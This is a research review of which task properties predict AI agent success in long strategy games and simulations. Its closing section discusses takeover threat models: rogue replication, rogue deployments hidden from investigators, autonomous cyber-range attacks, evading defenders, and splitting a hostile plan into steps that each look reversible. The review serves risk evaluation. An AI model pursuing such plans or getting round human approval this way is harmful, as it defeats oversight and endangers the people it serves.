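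The overall score was 58% across 142 commitments. Allowing 20 turns instead of 10 raised it only to 63%, so most of the missing actions weren't just a little late. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the commitments. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model on 92%.

There is no evidence that carrying out commitments or monitoring rivals wins games. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the smallest share of its commitments and had two of the three wins, while GPT-5.4 carried out a larger share and won nothing. Dropping a plan because an army has appeared is sensible, but RAG@10 counts it as a failure. Agents checked on their rivals near the end of 12 of the 20 defeats. A late check may come after the last chance to respond, and every check uses time and context.

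An experiment could test whether monitoring helps by automatically showing half the agents their rivals' progress every 20 turns. If this raised the win rate from the 13% seen in these 23 games to 30%, researchers would need about 90 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Even a much larger sample of the same kind wouldn't show which task-side measure best predicts success. Nineteen of the 23 games used the same map and settings, so plan depth, evidence delay and the other properties of the task were the same in nearly every game.

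#### A better scoreboard

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the older Civilization V for another benchmark, also named *CivBench*. They ran 307 eight-player games in which language models chose the strategy and the game's own program moved the pieces. They then trained several estimators to predict the winner from the state of the game at each turn. The best had an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.825 for the in-game score.

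The score did worst in games won by a route other than conquest. In 146 of the 551 games Chen and colleagues used for estimation, the winner wasn't the player their estimator had rated strongest over the whole game. So even a trained estimator often favours the wrong player for much of a game. It also rates positions, so it can be used to tell who is ahead but not which kinds of task an agent will find hard.

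None of the models was reliably better at strategy than the game's own rule-based program, and all are now old. Most changed their chosen route to victory two to six times per game, while the built-in program changed about 20 times. The models usually changed when their estimated chance of winning was already below 12.5%, an even share among eight players. Using strategy changes to predict defeat would therefore mostly identify players who were already losing.

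Ratings in these games also depended on how the agent received its information, so each rating applies to a model in a particular setup. When a weaker model summarised the game for the agent, Kimi-K2.5's rating rose by 67 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 99.

#### SAGA and the value of standing goals

*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about what helps an agent in a long strategy game, because it measures the effect of removing parts of an agent. The agent, also called SAGA, plays Freeciv through the CivRealm interface. It describes the map in words, looks up details only when it needs them, and makes separate plans for areas such as research, cities and the army. Every six turns, it reviews its progress and sets goals with deadlines, such as producing three settlers within ten turns.

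SAGA's average score after 150 turns was 60.7, compared with 47.8 and 43.7 for the two strongest of five other methods. With ten games per method, those two differences could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.10). SAGA's clearest lead was in buildings, averaging 16.3 compared with 7.5 or fewer for the others.

| Version of SAGA | Score | Technologies | Military | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.7 | 13.4 | 59.3 | 16.3 |
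| Without the verbal map | 45.3 | 12.3 | 38.3 | 10.3 |
| Without looking up details | 30.9 | 9.4 | 30.0 | 3.8 |
| Without regular reviews and goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 67.5 | 5.9 |

Removing the reviews and goals lowered the score by 26%, about three standard errors. The agent kept up its army but stopped finishing research and buildings, whose benefits come later. This fits the idea that agents neglect choices with delayed benefits, and that a standing goal helps prevent this. But the removed part had other functions too, including emergency replanning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having goals. Removing the ability to look up details lowered the score most, but that ability affects what an agent knows rather than how it plans.

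Liu and colleagues rebuilt SAGA for their own Freeciv games with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. This version scored 13.2, ahead of four other prompting methods but well behind agents trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 21 to 23. The game rejected 42% of its decisions as invalid, compared with 0.5% or less for the trained agents. A low score in a strategy game can therefore come from invalid decisions as well as poor strategy.

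#### Opponents and business simulations

An agent's success can depend more on the strength of its opponents than on any measured property of the game itself. *RTSGameBench* (2026) tests agents in real-time strategy games, where players act continuously instead of taking turns. In one full-game setting, an agent running on Gemini 3.7-Flash won 43% of games against built-in opponents at the lowest of three levels and none at the other two.

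A win or a loss in a full game reveals little about the hundreds of decisions behind it. Business simulations avoid this weakness. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, for example, tests how well an agent manages a simulated vending business over a long period and measures the result in money, which makes small differences between agents easier to detect. But if every agent runs the same business, no property of the task varies, which is also a limitation of the Civilization VI games.

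### The candidate measures side by side

The best available study of each measure uses a different outcome:

| Measure | Study and sample | Outcome | Result | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Kwa and colleagues, 170 tasks | Success rate averaged over models | Log time explained 83% of the variation between tasks | Mostly software |
| Decision count | Mittal, 10,664 runs of nine models | Success as steps increase | p^n fitted best in 28 of 36 cases, but one prediction was 63 points too high | Synthetic tasks |
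| Branching, as total tree size | Laidlaw and colleagues, 155 games | Actions an algorithm needed to learn a game | Rank correlation of 0.24, against 0.81 for the effective horizon | Mostly video games |
| Breadth of search (agent-side) | The four-in-a-row study, 14 models | Win rate | Models that considered more moves won more (p = 0.0025) | Board game |
| Lookahead depth (agent-side) | The four-in-a-row study, 14 models | Win rate | No effect detected, but a substantial one is possible | Board game |
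| Evidence delay | Pan and colleagues, 502 questions | Picking the better direction | Average accuracy fell from 62% to 21% | Software and AI research |
| Evidence delay, as scoreboard traps | Liu and colleagues, 600 trap pairs | Picking the better position | Frontier models were right on 26 to 34% | Strategy game |
| Reversibility | Ye and colleagues, four environments | Success with and without rewind | Rewind added 1 to 11 points for an agent that had practised with it | Puzzles and simulated chores |
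| Option value | Zhang, 30 stories and five models | Success in a story | Choosing what to read was worth 24 points to the best policy | Short stories |

Only the Freeciv row comes from a full strategy game, and its outcome is a judgement about positions rather than a win. Four-in-a-row has an opponent, but the board is small and both players can see all of it. The option-value figure describes the stories, so it doesn't show that models do worse as the value of waiting rises.

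The decision-count row is also weak because Mittal counted steps, many of which offered no real choice, and because most benchmarks contain few steps of any kind. In *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at 163 sequential-decision benchmarks and reported that most had a median of around ten steps and only four reached 100,000.

### What the others add to duration

Duration makes sense as the default measure because three people with a stopwatch can time a task, and because METR has been able to use the same unit to track AI progress from 2019 to now.

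Duration probably rises with most of the other measures too. A longer job usually contains more decisions, and more work happens before their effects appear. Liu and colleagues found that the correlation between current and final score in Freeciv fell from 0.81 in 60-turn games to 0.12 in 80-turn games, while traps rose from 30% to 54% of pairs. They compared only two lengths, though, and the trap rate in their main collection was 26%, so traps don't simply become more common as games get longer.

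Ge and colleagues report that *BRIDGE* (2026) found that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. The link is looser across varied benchmarks than in METR's collection. Krsteski and Meyer found a rank correlation of 0.42 between human time and fitted difficulty for 1,676 tasks with human times. METR's tasks have an R² of 0.83, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.91. The gap is probably due partly to METR's wide range of task lengths and partly to noise in Krsteski and Meyer's data, which averaged only 1.2 attempts per agent and task.

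Duration may also be a better predictor of how much work an agent does than of whether it succeeds. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary computer use, found that agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer. Of the tasks that took a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents. But so were 44% of those that took less than half an hour, because agents had trouble reading the screen and operating the programs.

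In software, at least one other measure probably improves predictions once duration is in the model. METR's messiness score explained about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained, though only on the tasks used to fit it. Ge and colleagues' features predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agent's average success rate did, but human time would be a harder baseline to beat.

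A measure can also appear to improve on duration when it only corrects errors in the recorded times. Suppose two tasks each have a recorded time of one hour, but one actually takes three. The longer task probably contains more decisions, so a decision count would help predict which task an agent will fail, even if decisions had no effect beyond the time they take. Errors of this size are common in METR's data, so a convincing test needs several careful timings of each task.

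### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would use tasks that take people equally long but differ in structure. The supplier's negotiation could have 4 or 12 terms, with 3 or 9 possible offers on each. The supplier could learn how it was doing after every round or only at the end. It could be free to withdraw offers, or bound by them. In some versions, it could get a firm delivery quote before committing. The designers would then add routine paperwork until every version took a skilled person 90 minutes.

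The researchers would have to time humans on each version to confirm that the versions are equally long. They should count failed attempts, unlike METR, and also record the human success rate.

With these tasks, the formula for success becomes

success = σ(a + b × log t + c₁D + c₂B + c₃E + c₄R + c₅V)

Here a is the agent's ability, t is human time, D is the number of consequential decisions, and B is the number of options at each. E is the evidence delay, R is 1 if the agent can undo its choices and 0 if it can't, and V is the commit-or-wait value. The other letters are weights that the researchers estimate from the results. Setting c₁ to c₅ to zero gives METR's formula.

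If every version of a task takes a human the same time, a model that uses only duration has to predict the same success rate for all of them, so any property that matters at all would predict better. The same tasks therefore also need versions lasting, say, 20 minutes and 6 hours. Those versions would differ only in the amount of paperwork, which understates how well duration predicts success, since longer real jobs usually involve more decisions. The final test of the fitted formula should use real tasks that nobody has adjusted.

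An agent that can undo everything without penalty rarely gains by waiting, so the researchers can vary V only in the versions with binding offers. The value of being able to undo a move depends on when the evidence arrives. A supplier that learns nothing until the last round has no reason to withdraw an earlier offer, so the formula needs an interaction term for R and E.

The test should then hold out whole scenarios. A formula fitted to some negotiations and tested on others may only capture what predicts success in negotiating. Krsteski and Meyer's predictions were much weaker on unseen benchmarks, and moving from software to strategy would be a larger change.

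Log loss is suitable for comparing the errors. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of runs when they can undo choices and 20% when they can't, with the two kinds of task equally common. A model that uses only duration predicts 50% every time and has a log loss of 0.69. Adding whether undo is available lowers the log loss to 0.50. If the two models did equally well on unseen scenarios, the extra measures would not be worth collecting.

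The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs per task. If success rates on tasks with the same structure have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect requires about 141 tasks with the property and 141 without it, however often agents repeat each one. If each scenario instead has matched versions with and without the property, and success rates on those versions have a correlation of 0.8, about 29 scenarios are enough to test one property.

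Full games would be an expensive way to do this. Andrews and colleagues paid $31 to $229 in model fees for each game of Civilization VI, so ten runs on each of 282 tasks would cost about $87,000 to $646,000. Shorter games designed for the purpose would be cheaper, and researchers could set their structure exactly.

Agent-side measures need to be collected separately. The researchers could record each agent's breadth of search, lookahead depth and monitoring rate in practice games, then test whether these improve predictions for other games. Using different games would prevent a losing position from affecting both the measure and the outcome.

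### A provisional ranking

When tasks range from minutes to days, duration is the best single predictor with good evidence behind it, and nothing in the table has beaten it on the same tasks. Among strategy tasks that take people about equally long, it can't help, and the evidence suggests this order for the others:

1. **Evidence delay.** It has direct support from a strategy game, and models also did worse on software choices when the evidence came later.
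2. **Reversibility.** Switching undo on and off gives unusually clean evidence, but from puzzles and simulated chores, and undo helped only agents trained to use it.
3. **Number of consequential decisions.** The argument from p^n is strong, but the experiments counted steps instead of decisions.
4. **Breadth of search.** It went with winning among 14 models in one small game.
5. **Option value.** The theory is well developed, but the evidence doesn't yet connect it to differences in success between tasks.
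6. **Lookahead depth and raw branching factor.** Depth had no detectable effect in four-in-a-row, and total tree size was a poor guide to which video games an algorithm could learn.

This order is more an informed guess than a finding. Evidence delay comes first mainly because someone has studied it in a strategy game, and that study shows that models misjudge positions, not that the delay makes them lose. Evidence delay and reversibility could easily switch places. Lookahead depth could also move up, since the models in the four-in-a-row study are old and mostly ignored their own deeper analysis. An agent that used that analysis might win more often by looking further ahead.

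## Plans made against opponents

Strategy games matter partly because they give some evidence of how AI systems would perform against real opponents. The most serious case would be an AI system carrying out its own hostile plan, such as seizing power or escaping human control. Nobody can safely test this, so evaluators and forecasters have used time horizons as indirect evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, treats long autonomous plans as necessary for loss of control. It cites time horizons to support its judgement that AI systems could not yet carry out such plans.

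Forecasters mostly use horizons to estimate when AI will automate AI research, which could lead to much more capable systems. METR warned in its January note that one such forecast, by the AI Futures Project, depends heavily on how fast horizon growth accelerates. Changing that assumption alone moves the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened the project's forecasts based on different evidence, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

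### METR's inference

In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two abilities that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the other is *rogue replication*, in which AI systems acquire and defend the resources they need to run independently of people.

The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months. It simulated many plausible growth rates and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the results, which METR took as the worst case, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other projections would also stay under 20 hours.

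METR wrote that this level "is still below what we consider necessary for a model to pose catastrophic risks" through either precursor. An agent with a horizon under 20 hours would probably fail more than half of the software tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. METR also expected agents to do worse outside benchmarks, since some could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Rogue replication would be harder still, because an agent hiding from police or fraud investigators would need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations". METR concluded that the overall takeover risk from OpenAI's agents over those six months was "very low", provided the trend held.

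It had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5 in an evaluation that METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes as assessing the risk of "catastrophic loss of control".

METR argued that a short horizon made a takeover unlikely, but it doesn't follow that a long horizon makes one likely. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but swimming fifty lengths doesn't prove that they can.

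Time horizons have since passed METR's limit. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November. The 2025 argument therefore no longer gives reassurance about the newest models, but its failure is not evidence that they could carry out a takeover.

In 2026, METR relied on much more than time horizons. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

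METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on how the company responded, which a time horizon doesn't measure. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

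### What an opponent changes

Many mistakes in a task like the database migration do no harm because nobody ever uses the faulty record, but an opponent looks for mistakes. Suppose a plan has 20 small flaws. If each has a 1% chance of causing trouble by accident, the chance of avoiding trouble is 82%. If an opponent has a 20% chance of finding and exploiting each flaw, that chance falls to about 1%.

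Against an opponent, the best move also depends on the opponent's replies. In the 90-minute negotiation, rivals' offers are sealed, so a supplier could in principle choose all twelve of its offers beforehand. If a rival could instead see each offer and respond in one of three ways, a complete plan would need an offer for every possible sequence of replies, or 265,720 instructions instead of twelve. No supplier would write that many, so it would have to predict the rival's likely responses.

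*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives some evidence of how much competition adds to the difficulty of planning. Agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Competitors gradually raise the quality that customers expect, and they match broad improvements faster than those aimed at one group of customers. The best research plan therefore depends partly on how competitors respond. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more cash than they started with, and no model matched a simple rule-based program.

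Removing the competitor made the task much easier. When the simulation ran for only 50 days, a tenth of its usual length, every model still ended with less cash than it started with. This suggests that length was not the main difficulty, though a new company spends money before it earns any, and 50 days may be too short to earn it back.

Opponents also make retries scarce, because a failed attempt can alert them. If a plan has a 20% chance of success and the agent can try five times, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure has an even chance of alerting an opponent who then blocks all further attempts, that chance falls to 33%. If every failure alerts the opponent, it falls to 20%. The repair formula has the same weakness, since an agent can't undo being noticed.

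*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses "time horizon" in a different sense, to mean how long a person or group pursues a harmful goal. An attacker with more time can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts, but a longer campaign also gives the defender more time to notice it.

When a plan allows only one attempt, a 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether an agent can carry it out reliably. With the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, an agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50% success would have an extrapolated horizon of about three minutes at 99%. METR estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, far more than it has.

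Finally, an opponent can prepare for a plan it predicts. Suppose a supplier can improve its offer on any one of four terms, and its rival has time to prepare a response to only one of them. A supplier that always improves the same term will face a prepared response every time, while one that chooses at random will face one a quarter of the time. METR's software tasks don't reward unpredictability, because nothing in them prepares for the agent's choices.

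### The UK's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well agents carry out long attack plans in simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. It counts how many steps each agent completes. For one network, The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines, it also estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. That estimate is uncertain, since *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) gives 14 hours for the same network.

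The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Runs that completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
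| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Counting steps shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Opus 4.6's runs ranged from 11 steps to 22, according to Bowley.

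The step counts also provide a rough check of the p^n formula. If every step had the same chance of ending a run, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would average about 18 steps, rather than the observed 22. With only ten runs, the difference could be chance, or the hardest steps may come late. The formula also assumes that one failure ends the attempt, but agents in this network could fail and try again without penalty.

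#### Steps compared with hours

AISI estimates cyber time horizons from a separate set of narrower tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. In February it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes the horizons comparable but means they understate what the models can do.

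Mythos Preview completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, despite the token limit. Yet it finished The Last Ones in only 6 of 10 runs, even with 40 times as many tokens. Under METR's formula with a slope of 0.86, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on 20-hour tasks should succeed about 73% of the time on ten-hour tasks, not 100%.

The gap is what we'd expect if combining many steps adds difficulty beyond the extra hours, but six tasks are too few to be sure. If the model either always or never completed a given task, and each task had a 73% chance of being one it always completes, the chance of it completing all six would be about 15%.

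#### The missing defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and no penalty for agents whose actions would set off an alarm. AISI therefore wrote in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Zero Energy was a harder test because it had stronger security and its designers didn't deliberately include a way in, so the agents had to find their own. AISI spent five months building it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate is probably at least 78%.

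These agents carried out a long plan without being given a list of options, which is much more than the puzzle and board-game results would have suggested. But they didn't face an opponent who could respond, because the network had automated protection and no human or AI responders (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

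*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tested an attacking agent on the same network with and without a defender. The agent took over every machine when the network was undefended. When an AI defender watched the network and responded, the attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55%. An estimate of how many hours a human would need to attack the undefended network would not have predicted that drop.

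The experiment dates from April, so the percentages may not hold for newer models. Mayoral-Vilches notes that better AI helps both attackers and defenders, so the effect of a defender could grow or shrink as models improve.

### Whether horizons overstate or understate the danger

METR argued in 2025 that benchmark results overstate what agents can do in the real world. The drop against an AI defender supports this, as does METR's 2026 finding that agents good at long software projects were weaker at stealth. In METR's own tasks, single mistakes also rarely carry a penalty, and there are no other autonomous agents. But the stealth evidence is from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

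Horizons could also understate the danger, because a harmful plan can be short. METR acknowledged in 2025 that AI systems might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging work at AI companies or other institutions, without first achieving either precursor. The run Wang and colleagues described, in which an agent renamed its account, lasted 22 minutes and included only two outside changes. It was an ordinary failure, not a hostile plan, but it shows that very few actions can decide an outcome.

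A 50% success rate is also a strange threshold for judging catastrophic risk, since a 5% chance of a takeover would be alarming. On the curve with a slope of 0.86, an agent with a ten-hour horizon has a 5% chance of completing a task of about 300 hours. No task collection described so far has tasks long enough to check this.

Many copies of an agent could divide a plan between them, but a time horizon measures only serial work. Copies could also make separate attempts. If ten copies each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by the same model usually agree, so the copies would often fail together. Each failure could also alert the defender.

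An agent might rehearse a plan in simulation before acting. The strongest agents in Chen and colleagues' business simulation wrote programs to forecast their cash and customer losses under different scenarios, but still did worse than the rule-based program. Rehearsal works best when the simulation is accurate, and an opponent with reason to hide its intentions is especially hard to simulate.

A hostile plan might also consist of steps that each look reversible. A defender who could probably undo any one of them might still be unable to undo them all, as the earlier ten-step calculation showed. Approving each step separately could therefore allow a result that nobody can reverse. None of the reversibility studies described above tested this on a hostile plan.
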